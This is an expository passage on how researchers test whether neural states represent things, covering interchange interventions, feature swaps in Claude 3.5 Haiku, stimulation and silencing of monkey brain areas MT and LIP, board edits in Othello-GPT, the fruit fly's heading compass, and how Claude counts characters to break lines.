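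When the earlier test is repeated with this map, the input (1, 1, 1, 0) gives D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which translates into B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. To set B₁ to 0 while leaving B₂ alone, the researcher has to change D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1. The output copies D₂ and becomes "same", as the three-gate circuit predicts. But D₂ is the answer, so the researcher has used the map to compute the correct output and then written it in directly. The three-gate circuit is formally an abstraction of this circuit, even though this circuit never performs the three-gate circuit's last step.

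A rotation could not have done this, because whether D₁ equals D₂ isn't a weighted sum of the two, just as whether a staircase lamp is on isn't a weighted sum of the positions of its two switches. This limit is one reason to prefer linear maps. If researchers allow any map, then under mild conditions every algorithm that solves the task is provably an abstraction of every network that solves it.

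Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the second circuit implements the three-gate algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher perfect control over the output. They deny that such a claim always explains how a system succeeds. Sun and Toneva (2026) are more cautious in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, where they treat a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient to show that a network truly implements an algorithm.

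### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Language models sometimes answer questions when the text doesn't state the intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". The model may first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas. Or it may have learned to connect "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin" directly, in which case any activity related to Texas could be a by-product.

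The researchers found features related to Texas that were active even though the word "Texas" wasn't in the text. They suppressed these and inserted features for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been a by-product, the answer should have stayed "Austin". Inserting features for a Canadian province, China or the Byzantine Empire also produced the matching capital, although the researchers had to insert the features more strongly for some of these places.

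This is a looser test than an interchange intervention because the researchers chose the strength of the inserted features. It shows that the model can use these features to select which capital to name, but not how much the answer normally depends on them. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both routes at once.

The swap also doesn't show whether the features represent California or the answer "Sacramento", since either would produce the same result. Asking about another fact, such as the state's governor, would distinguish the two, because only features for California should lead the model to the governor's name. For the original sentence, Lindsey and colleagues found a separate group of features that led the model to name a capital and worked together with the Texas features. This is consistent with the Texas features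 representing the state rather than its capital.

### The same variable on new inputs

Every test so far used inputs much like those the researchers had in mind when they wrote the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who has succeeded with pairs of shapes and faces and then sees arrows pointing up or down. If the child has learned the three-comparison method, she should succeed with arrows too. If she fails, the state that seemed to represent sameness did so, at best, only for some kinds of things. What a state represents can therefore depend on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

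Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables found on familiar inputs help predict what a model does on unfamiliar ones. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another Meta model. In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John handed a drink to" with the name that appears only once, here Mary. Earlier work had located a variable for whether that name is the first or the second of the two.

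To predict whether the model will get a new sentence right, they take this variable's state from the new sentence and insert it into several sentences the model is known to complete correctly. Suppose the new sentence has Chinese names and the model chooses the first one. The inserted state should then make the model choose the first name in the other sentences too, and answer "John" in the one above. If the inserted state does this reliably, the model probably handled the new sentence by its usual method, and they predict that its answer is correct. This method, which they call counterfactual simulation, requires no examples of wrong answers.

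The obvious alternative is to trust the model's confidence, the probability it gave its own answer. The table compares the two methods on changed inputs. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of the four versions the researchers tried.

| Task | What changed | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
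|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence with a name | Names from another language | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Say whether a price lies between two others | Currency format | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recall a fact | Worked examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | An added distraction | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings with changed inputs. Decoders trained to predict correctness from other parts of the model's state often did well on familiar inputs but much worse on changed ones. On the price task, for example, a decoder that read the end of the prompt scored 0.96 on familiar inputs but 0.63 after the currency format changed.

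This is a useful check on distributed alignment search, because a rotation that fit only chance features of the original examples should help little with new names or currencies. The advantage was largest on tasks with a clear algorithm, such as choosing a name. It was small for the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their format, so the algorithm describes only a small part of what the model does.

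Huang and colleagues found that states with higher swap accuracy generally predicted correctness better on familiar inputs, but this relation disappeared as swap accuracy approached 100%. Some states in early layers passed nearly every swap test but predicted correctness poorly on changed inputs. This is probably because the model computes these early steps correctly even when it goes on to answer incorrectly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two states do about equally well under swaps, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's successes and failures.

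## Evidence from stimulating and silencing: the role in action

The commuter's state S also has a role in action, because it makes the commuter leave at a particular time. Researchers can test for this kind of role by producing a state and seeing whether the behaviour that suits its supposed content follows, or by removing the state and seeing whether that behaviour gets worse.

In both tests, the change in behaviour has to fit the content the activity is thought to represent. Numbing a commuter's legs would keep the commuter in the office, but the nerves in the legs don't represent the departure time. A fire alarm at 17:25 would make the commuter leave at the right moment, even though the alarm has nothing to do with trains. If S holds the departure time, a commuter without S should still be able to walk to the station but no longer know when to set out.

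### Seven conditions for linking neurons to perception

Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, list seven conditions that a set of neurons should meet if it plays a critical role in a perception:

1. Researchers measure the neurons' responses and the animal's responses in comparable ways.
2. The neurons fire differently for the different stimuli in the task.
3. These differences are reliable enough to account for the animal's precision.
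4. When the same stimulus appears repeatedly, fluctuations in the firing predict the animal's answer each time.
5. Interfering with the firing changes what the animal reports.
6. The firing doesn't depend on which movement the animal uses to answer.
7. Removing some or all of the neurons makes perception measurably worse, even if only slightly or briefly.

Parker and Newsome call these conditions idealised, and think confidence should grow as neurons meet more of them. Recordings can test most of them, but the fifth and seventh require an intervention. Two experiments on monkeys show that neurons can meet the fourth condition very well and still seem to fail the seventh.

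### Pushing a monkey's judgement of motion

Each neuron in the motion-sensitive area MT fires most for one direction of movement, and neighbouring cells are tuned to similar directions. A weak current can therefore excite a group of cells with mostly the same tuning. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes a series of experiments that used this arrangement.

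The monkeys watched a cloud of dots. Some moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest jumped about at random. The monkeys reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

The researchers first compared single neurons with the whole animal. They imagined an observer who saw only the firing of one neuron and of an otherwise identical neuron with the opposite preference. The observer always chose the direction preferred by whichever neuron fired more. In one recording, this observer needed 4.4% of the dots to move together to be right 82% of the time, while the monkey needed 6.1%. For 76% of the 60 neurons tested, the observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's.

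The researchers then stimulated the cells on half the trials, in random order, while the dots were on the screen. Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of the 62 sites tested in three monkeys. At 29 of those 30, it made the monkey choose the cells' preferred direction more often.

They expressed the effect as the percentage of moving dots that would have changed the choices by the same amount. This was 7.7% at one site and 20.1% at another. Suppose 10% of the dots move left while the current excites cells that prefer rightward motion. At the first site, the monkey should choose as if 2.3% of the dots were moving left. At the second, it should choose as if about 10% were moving right, so it would usually report the wrong direction, much as the commuter with the altered S leaves for a train that isn't there.

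Two findings suggest that the current didn't work by pushing the eyes directly towards one of the lights. The position of the lights varied widely between experiments and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. The current also had little or no effect when the dots were outside the part of the view that the stimulated cells responded to, whereas a direct push on the eyes should have worked wherever the dots were.

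The removal test gave a matching result. After the researchers destroyed a small part of MT on one side of the brain, a monkey needed three to eight times as many moving dots to judge motion on the opposite side of its view. Its judgements of motion on the same side as the damage did not get worse, nor did its ability to see the orientation of faint, stationary stripes.

This damage alone didn't show that MT supplies information about direction. As Newsome and colleagues point out, MT might just keep active another area that holds the information. The stimulation results make this unlikely, because if MT only gave general support to another area, stimulating it would not favour rightward choices at one site and leftward choices at a site a quarter of a millimetre away.

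### Silencing an area that follows the decision

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) lies further along the route from vision to eye movements. When a monkey judges motion and then looks at a target to report its choice, many LIP neurons fire faster and faster before it looks at the target in their part of the view. Their firing rises more steeply when the motion is stronger. A popular theory is therefore that these neurons represent the evidence accumulated so far for choosing that target.

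Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys. To measure how closely a neuron followed the choice, they compared trials with exactly the same stimulus and calculated the probability that the neuron fired more on a trial that ended in one choice than on a trial that ended in the other. A neuron unrelated to the choice would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

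They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for hours, and checked with electrodes that the cells had stopped firing. They fitted the monkeys' choices with

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

where P is the probability of choosing one particular target and x is the strength of motion towards it, with a negative sign for motion the other way. The slope β measures sensitivity to motion, and α measures bias towards one target.

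Silencing MT reduced β by 68.5%. An unbiased monkey that used to judge a motion stimulus correctly 90% of the time would now be correct about 67% of the time. Silencing LIP reduced β by only 3.7%, which would lower the 90% to about 89%, and the change was not statistically significant (P = 0.16 over 21 sessions). The bias didn't change noticeably either. LIP therefore seemed to matter less than MT for making the choice, even though its activity followed the choice more closely.

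The injections in LIP did affect behaviour in another task. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often. Their eye movements to that side also became less accurate. The drug was therefore working, and LIP had some role in choosing where to look.

Katz and colleagues suggest that the activity in LIP may be feedback from a decision made elsewhere, or a product of long training. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) uses silencing to look for such feedback in visual areas. It compares choice-related electrical signals before and after the local neurons are silenced, since a signal that remains can't depend on those neurons' firing.

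### A bias that faded within the session

Six years later, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) did find an effect of silencing LIP. The team silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, on one side of the brain, and followed the monkeys' choices trial by trial. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

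In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias, they were right on only about 60% of the trials where that target was correct, compared with 80% to 100% of the trials where the other target was correct. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by the 500th. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

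The silenced cells did not recover during the session. At the end, the researchers offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides, and the animals still preferred the treat on the unaffected side. Something else in the brain had apparently taken over LIP's part in the trained task, though the study doesn't show what.

Jeurissen and colleagues think the earlier experiment left too many relevant neurons working, so any effect was smaller and faded sooner. They add that the monkeys may have had little reason to build up evidence over time, because the moving patches were highly visible. But Katz and colleagues looked for compensation and found no sign of it within or between sessions. They also placed both targets on the affected side, to make it harder for the other half of the brain to compensate, and performance still did not clearly change.

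The later result is strong evidence that LIP has a role in these decisions, but it doesn't show that LIP represents evidence about motion. Silencing LIP mainly biased choices against one target and didn't consistently reduce sensitivity. Losing the evidence for that target could produce this bias, but so could losing a state that represents how worthwhile the target is. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the effect to a change in a target's value or prior probability. They argue that sensitivity could be preserved because LIP on the other side of the brain was intact and represents the evidence for both choices.

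In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, while recording from LIP. Activity in LIP built up for longer and was 28% higher just before the decision ended. This suggests that a stage after LIP determines how much build-up is enough to end a decision.

### A network that learned from lists of Othello moves

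Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of this kind on an artificial network. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained the original Othello-GPT, a small language model, to predict the next move using only lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers never gave it a board, the rules or even the fact that C4 is next to C5.

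In Othello, a player must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose A4 holds my disc, B4 holds yours and C4 is empty. I can play at C4 because that traps your disc. If the disc at B4 were mine, this row wouldn't make C4 a legal move. So the legal moves depend on the discs' colours, which the list of moves doesn't state.

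Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because a version trained without any games starting with C5, one of the four possible openings, still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained decoders to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear decoders were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. A non-linear decoder, which was a small neural network, was wrong on 1.7% at the best layer.

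As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, such a decoder might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Li and colleagues had partly addressed this by training the same kind of decoder on an untrained model, where its error stayed above 25%. But a trained model might compute only part of the board and the decoder the rest, so the researchers also needed to test whether the model used the board.

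### Changing one square

Li and colleagues changed a square by adjusting the activations in small steps until the decoder classified the square as a different colour. They did this at the latest move, in five successive layers. They then compared the model's predictions for the next move with the moves that would be legal on the changed board.

If the changed board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the model's eight most probable squares. Each illegal move among them counted as one error, and so did each legal move missing from them. Measured against the changed board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

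The researchers also tried boards that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned the right moves for these boards from examples, so it must have combined the edited square with others in much the way the rules require.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that non-linear decoders were unnecessary. When they classified discs by owner instead of colour, as Garg later did, a linear decoder was correct for up to 99.6% of squares.

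This also made the edits much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, the researchers added one vector to the activations at each layer:

**x**′ = **x** + α**p**

Here **p** is the decoder's direction for "mine" on that square, and α is the strength of the intervention. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc from the represented board and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

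Editing the same directions that predict the board changes the moves in the way the rules predict, which supports describing the discs by owner.

### What later work supports and disputes

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the research to other language models and again supports the main result, that they learn the structure of the game.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) repeated the edits in models that had learned two versions of the game at once. In one version, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from a decoder trained on ordinary Othello changed the represented board in this version nearly as well as directions from a decoder trained on the version itself. The models therefore seem to use much of the same board representation for games with different rules.

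They also scrambled the names of the squares, so the same game produced a completely different list of words. The decoder directions for the two vocabularies looked unrelated, with an average similarity of about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. The two sets share the relations between squares, even though the words for the squares differ.

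Another result suggests that the board representation helps predict more than the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a smaller Othello model with "myopic" training, which doesn't optimize the model's internal state at one move to help with later predictions. The board was much harder to decode from this model. The model also learned less well overall, which could explain some of the difference, but an edit scored only on the next move may miss part of what the board representation does.

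The most serious challenge concerns a version trained on championship games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a finding by Vafa and colleagues that this version can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games if someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. A model that relied only on an accurate representation of the board would not fail in either way.

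The championship version was already the weaker model, however. Li and colleagues trained it on about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the version trained on random games. Its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time, and non-linear decoders were wrong on at least 9% of squares. Its failures therefore don't undermine the evidence from editing the random-game version.

But Cao and colleagues found that even that version gives some probability to illegal moves, and that the total grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. They could also decode from its activations whether a move was legal and which rule an illegal move broke, but they leave to future work whether changing those activations changes the model's moves.

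### When silencing has no effect

A system may use a state even if intervening on that state produces no change. Suppose the commuter has a second state, T, that also holds the departure time. The table shows three possible arrangements and what the commuter would do in each after losing S, T or both.

| State removed | If only T controls leaving | If S and T each suffice | If S controls leaving, and T can take over later |
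|---|---|---|---|
| S | On time | On time | Wrong at first, then on time |
| T | Wrong time | On time | On time |
| Both | Wrong time | Wrong time | Wrong time |

An experimenter who removes only S and averages over many evenings could easily mistake any of these arrangements for the first. Removing both states can reveal a backup, and analyzing the first evenings separately can reveal a takeover. The fading bias after LIP was silenced looks like the third arrangement. MT may have backups too. The monkeys with small lesions recovered within a week, and even destroying all of MT on one side caused a permanent loss smaller than the initial one.

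Baker, Lansdell and Kording require that a representation be the only state with its causal role. Takeovers are a problem for this requirement, as second copies are. Parker and Newsome's seventh condition is easier to meet because even a brief deficit satisfies it.

Silencing an area can also make it seem to have a role it doesn't have. Jeurissen and colleagues point to earlier work showing that silencing an area can impair behaviour even if the area doesn't perform the function being studied, because the silencing disturbs other areas connected to it.

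Othello-GPT is similarly resistant to edits. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of the disc at C4 in the fifth layer, but by the sixth layer the decoder's output was the old colour again. The new colour lasted when they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the model's predictions changed.

There are at least two explanations, and in both the edit was incomplete. The edits changed only the state at the latest position in the move list, so later layers could copy the old colour from states at earlier positions. Information from earlier layers may also remain in the edited state, because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it.

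The other explanation is self-repair, also called the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network change what they do after an intervention and restore the usual output. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* favours a simpler account, in which several layers add to a shared representation of the board and several read from it. The board may then be readable from one layer, even though reliably changing the model's moves requires editing several.

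### When a push works too well

A successful push can mislead as well, because it may put the system into a condition that never occurs naturally. Suppose a network's answer is "leave" whenever

a + max(0, b − 4) > 1

and that b always lies between 0 and 3 on real inputs. The value of b might follow the departure time perfectly, so a decoder could read the time from it. But max(0, b − 4) is then always 0, so b never affects the answer. If a researcher pushes b up to 6, the second term becomes 2 and the network's answer changes to "leave", even when a is 0.

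The push shows that b can affect the answer, but not that it ever does so on real inputs. An interchange intervention, which would copy in the value of b from another real input, would correctly have no effect. Searching for the directions with the largest effect on behaviour carries a related risk of false positives.

Electrical stimulation is also unnatural. Newsome and colleagues acknowledge that the current almost certainly reached cells with other preferred directions in some experiments, and that its effects could have spread through connections between neurons. Katz and colleagues raise the concern about spread for an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP influenced monkeys' decisions. The pulses can travel along nerve fibres in both directions and excite connected areas, so LIP itself may not have been responsible.

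The case for MT is stronger because the stimulation had the same effect as a moderate change in the real stimulus would have had, and because silencing MT impaired the same judgement. In the network above, b could pass at most the first of these two tests, because silencing b changes nothing.

The edits to several layers of Othello-GPT are less conclusive. Chawla and colleagues warn that editing all eight layers may be stronger than necessary, and they had not fully optimised the strength of their push. This may partly explain their success with another game's decoder. The directions for ordinary Othello and for the version with disappearing discs had a similarity of about 0.67. If both directions have length 1, a push of 5 along one also moves the state by about 3.4 along the other. A strong enough push can therefore work even when its direction is only roughly right.

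Late in the game, it is also less clear how much the model normally relies on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the model often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. It may use a shortcut, since by then most squares are full and an empty one is increasingly likely to be a legal move.

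Edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model may use both methods, with the board correcting an early guess. Or the edits may give the board more influence over late moves than it normally has.

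## Evidence from tracing a whole circuit

Researchers could change Othello-GPT's board and predict its next moves without knowing which parts of the network computed the board or which parts used it. Tracing how a network computes and uses a state can answer questions that such an edit leaves open. In the commuter example, S might have held the departure time or the time to leave. It holds the departure time if later cells subtract the walking time from it before comparing the result with the clock, and the time to leave if they compare it with the clock directly.

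Researchers have traced two circuits nearly this far, one in the fruit fly's brain and one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that planned the rhyme "rabbit". Both circuits include a step that compares two quantities.

### A compass in the fly's brain

The ellipsoid body is a small ring in the middle of the fly's brain, and neurons called EPG cells divide it into wedges. At any moment, the EPG cells in one part of the ring are much more active than the others. This bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns and stays in place when the fly stops.

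To record the bump, researchers fix a fly under a microscope and let it walk on a ball that floats on air. A bright bar on the surrounding screen moves as the fly turns, like a distant landmark. The bump could then represent either the fly's heading or the bar's position on its retina. But *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* reports that the bump also follows the fly's turns in darkness, without the bar. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that the bump stays aligned with heading while a fly follows the edge of an odour plume, using the wind as its landmark.

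The offset between the bump's position on the ring and the fly's heading differs from fly to fly. When the bar is straight ahead, the bump may be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another. A researcher therefore has to calibrate the compass for each fly before reading a heading from it. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* attributes the offset to learning at the inhibitory connections between visual neurons and EPG cells.

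### How a ring of cells keeps one bump

Theorists had proposed a mechanism for such a compass, the ring attractor, decades earlier. In a ring attractor, cells excite their neighbours and inhibit the whole ring. Take eight cells 45° apart, and let each cell update its activity by this rule:

next activity = max(0, own activity + activity of both neighbours − half the ring's total)

Suppose three adjacent cells have activities 1, 2 and 1, and the rest are at 0. The total is 4, so every cell loses 2 to inhibition. The middle cell gets 1 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the cells beside it get 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The next cells out would get 1 − 2 = −1, which the rule turns into 0. The bump can therefore persist without input at any of the eight positions.

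Adding a bump of 2, 4 and 2 on the opposite side raises the total to 12 and the inhibition to 6. The middle of the stronger bump keeps an activity of 8 − 6 = 2, but every cell in the weaker bump drops to 0. This suits a compass, since a fly can only face one way at a time.

When the fly turns, another type of cell, PEN, passes activity to a neighbouring part of the ring. One set of PEN cells pushes the bump clockwise and another pushes it anticlockwise. In the eight-cell ring, shifting the excitation one cell around the ring moves the whole bump by 45°.

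### Moving the bump with light

*Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (Kim, Rouault and colleagues, 2017) tested this mechanism in tethered flying flies. The researchers aimed a laser at EPG cells carrying a light-sensitive protein in one part of the ring. A new bump formed there, and the old one faded away. After the researchers switched off the laser, the new bump settled at a natural height and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

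When the researchers lit two places at once, they could always suppress the bump at one by raising the laser power at the other, as mutual inhibition predicts. The bump's gradual drift in the flies also helped to rule out a simpler circuit, in which cells compete but don't support their neighbours. In that circuit, a bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away.

These results show that EPG cells help to maintain the bump and don't just copy one that exists elsewhere. Moving the bump had no significant effect on the flies' behaviour, so the results don't show that the fly steers by it.

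### Heading and goal

To steer, a fly has to compare its heading with the direction it wants to go. Hungry flies in the virtual environment often walk for hundreds of body lengths at a fixed angle to the bar, and different flies choose different angles. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this goal direction in a second type of neuron, FC2, which also carries a bump.

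While the fly walks straight, its heading and goal are the same, so either bump could represent either one. To separate them, the researchers made the bar jump by 90° and held it there for two seconds. A heading signal should then move by 90°, while a goal signal should stay in place. On average, the EPG bump moved by about 90° and the FC2 bump didn't measurably move. The researchers used only trials in which the fly later turned back to its old heading, because in the other trials its goal might have changed.

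The researchers then used light to move the FC2 bump back and forth between two places. The 16 flies tended to take up two headings that differed by 166° on average, close to the 173° the researchers expected from the places they had lit. Flies without the light-sensitive protein didn't do this. The researchers had chosen the value that the animal acted on, as with the commuter's altered S.

### The comparison

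PFL3 cells receive input from both the heading and the goal circuits. Mussells Pires and colleagues describe one cell's firing rate as

f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref))

where H is the fly's heading and G its goal. H_pref and G_pref are the angles that excite the cell most, d is the relative strength of the goal input, and f is a nonlinear function. With the best values for the unknowns, this formula explained 95% of the variation in the cells' average responses.

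The function f turns the sum into a comparison by making the total output depend on how well the heading and goal agree. Suppose four cells receive the heading pattern (1, 0, −1, 0). Adding an identical goal pattern gives (2, 0, −2, 0), and adding the opposite pattern gives (0, 0, 0, 0). Both total zero. If f sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest, the totals become 4 and 0. A goal at right angles gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which totals 2 after f is applied.

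To work out which way to turn, the fly uses several shifted copies of its heading. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of this circuit. In the model, one group of PFL3 cells receives the heading shifted 67.5° to the right and drives right turns, while another receives it shifted 67.5° to the left and drives left turns. PFL2 cells receive it shifted 180°. The table gives the angle between each copy and the goal. The cells are more active when that angle is smaller.

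| Where the fly faces | Copy for right turns | Copy for left turns | Reversed copy | What the fly does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 67.5° | 67.5° | 180° | Keeps straight |
| 30° left of the goal | 37.5° | 97.5° | 150° | Turns right |
| 30° right of the goal | 97.5° | 37.5° | 150° | Turns left |
| Directly away from the goal | 112.5° | 112.5° | 0° | Turns fast, either way |

With only the PFL3 copies, a fly facing directly away from its goal could get stuck, because the left and right signals would balance. But Westeinde and colleagues found that flies facing that way turned quickly. PFL2 cells were most active at that heading, and stimulating them made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction.

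PFL3 cells connect directly to DNa02, a neuron that helps to steer the fly, according to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that stimulating the endings of PFL3 cells on one side of the brain made flies turn to that side, though nothing happened in 8% of trials. Stimulating a similar-looking cell type, PFL1, didn't make flies turn. In another task, flies had to keep walking in the direction a wind had come from after it stopped. With roughly 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells silenced, they managed about one fewer of the six directions tested, much as the researchers' model predicted. Flies with silenced EPG cells could still turn into the wind while it blew, but they couldn't return to that direction afterwards.

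The comparison rules out some interpretations of the FC2 bump that recordings alone would allow. For example, the bump can't be a command to turn left, because the same bump leads to a left turn, a right turn or no turn, depending on the fly's heading. The longer walk to the station was a similar test of S.

### What the wiring map adds

Researchers have also mapped the compass's connections with electron microscopes. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* confirms that the compass has the main components of a ring attractor, and reports other connections that nobody had predicted. In 2021, *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* used the shifts in the wiring to propose that PFL3 cells direct turns towards a goal, and the 2024 experiments supported this. The paper also proposed that PFL2 cells direct forward walking,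 but when Westeinde and colleagues stimulated those cells, walking flies turned and stepped backwards.

A wiring map can suggest what a cell does, but it leaves out how excitable each cell is and how strongly each connection acts. Modellers have to choose these values, often by adjusting them until the model works. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tests whether conclusions about wiring hold when the values are chosen differently. In the compass model, the real layout was necessary for a lasting bump under every procedure Liu tried. But a conclusion about one part of the fly's olfactory learning circuit reversed when Liu allowed only values consistent with other measurements.

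Even the wiring is uncertain. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compared nine versions of the compass map from four flies. Changing only the method for detecting synapses in one fly altered its map by about 80% of the smallest difference between two flies. Models trained on these maps to hold a heading were accurate to within 2°, but their error rose to between 10° and 28° when every connection became 1% stronger or weaker.

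The eight-cell ring is similarly fragile. If every connection is 1% too strong, the bump grows by 1% at each step and doubles after about 70 steps. In real flies, the compass drifts only gradually in the dark, so something probably makes it more robust than these models. The evidence that the EPG bump represents heading is therefore stronger than the evidence for any detailed model of how the ring works.

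### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Many of the documents that language models learn from have lines of limited width. To continue such a document correctly, a model has to predict where each line will end. This is difficult because the model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers, and the input doesn't include the number of characters in each token.

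Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines to fit a fixed width. In their main example, the lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, but only 8 remain, so the model should start a new line.

The researchers first tried fitting decoders and swapping activations, and made little progress. They were looking for a mixture of the current position and the line width, but the model represents the two separately, and they didn't expect it to represent the width only at line breaks. They learned which quantities to look for, and where, from features like those that revealed the planned rhyme.

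The count begins with the length of each token, which researchers can read from the vector the model assigns to it. Attention heads, which are parts of a layer that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, then add up the lengths. Heads in the first layer work roughly by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about 4 characters, then correcting for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

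For example, during the first four tokens of a line, one head draws mainly on the line break, and its output favours a count of about 4 × 4 = 16. Later in the line it draws on recent tokens instead, and its output favours higher counts. Other heads switch at different points. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

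These steps help distinguish a count of characters from a count of tokens. The two rise together in ordinary text, so a decoder might not separate them. But a circuit that only counted tokens would not need to correct for token length.

### A curved path instead of a straight line

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations separately for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, rather than a straight line, even though a linear decoder predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Six directions capture 95% of the variation in the averages. Ten features are active over overlapping stretches of the curve. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for instance, and another between about 45 and 65. The researchers compare these features to place cells.

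A curve lets the model keep neighbouring counts distinct without using very large activations for the high ones. It also makes the count easier to compare with the line width. A head sets how much to take from an earlier position by computing a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. If the count and the width each lay on a straight line, the dot product would in effect multiply them. A count of 42 with a width of 50 would score 2,100, while a count of 60 with a width of 80 would score 4,800, even though the second line of text has much more room left.

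On a circle, the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose each character takes up 2°, and a head rotates the count forward by 16°, or eight characters, before comparing it with the width. A count of 42 then lines up with a width of 50 and scores 1, as does a count of 72 with a width of 80. A count of 12 ends up 60° from a width of 50 and scores 0.5. The head responds most strongly when eight characters remain, whatever the width.

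Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this on the real curve, each with a different rotation. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the summed output of several heads differs between the two. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum can show whether the word fits. The researchers used these directions to build a rule that separated real line breaks from other positions with a score of 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5.

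### What happened when researchers changed the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by removing from one early layer the directions that carry it. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

The researchers also replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts. A count of 40 or less would leave enough room for "aluminum", so the model should continue the line. Changing only the six directions in three early layers was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the later state for the remaining space had the same effect. These edits use averages over many texts, so they test the count less precisely than a swap from one matched text would, but their results are consistent with the rest of the circuit.

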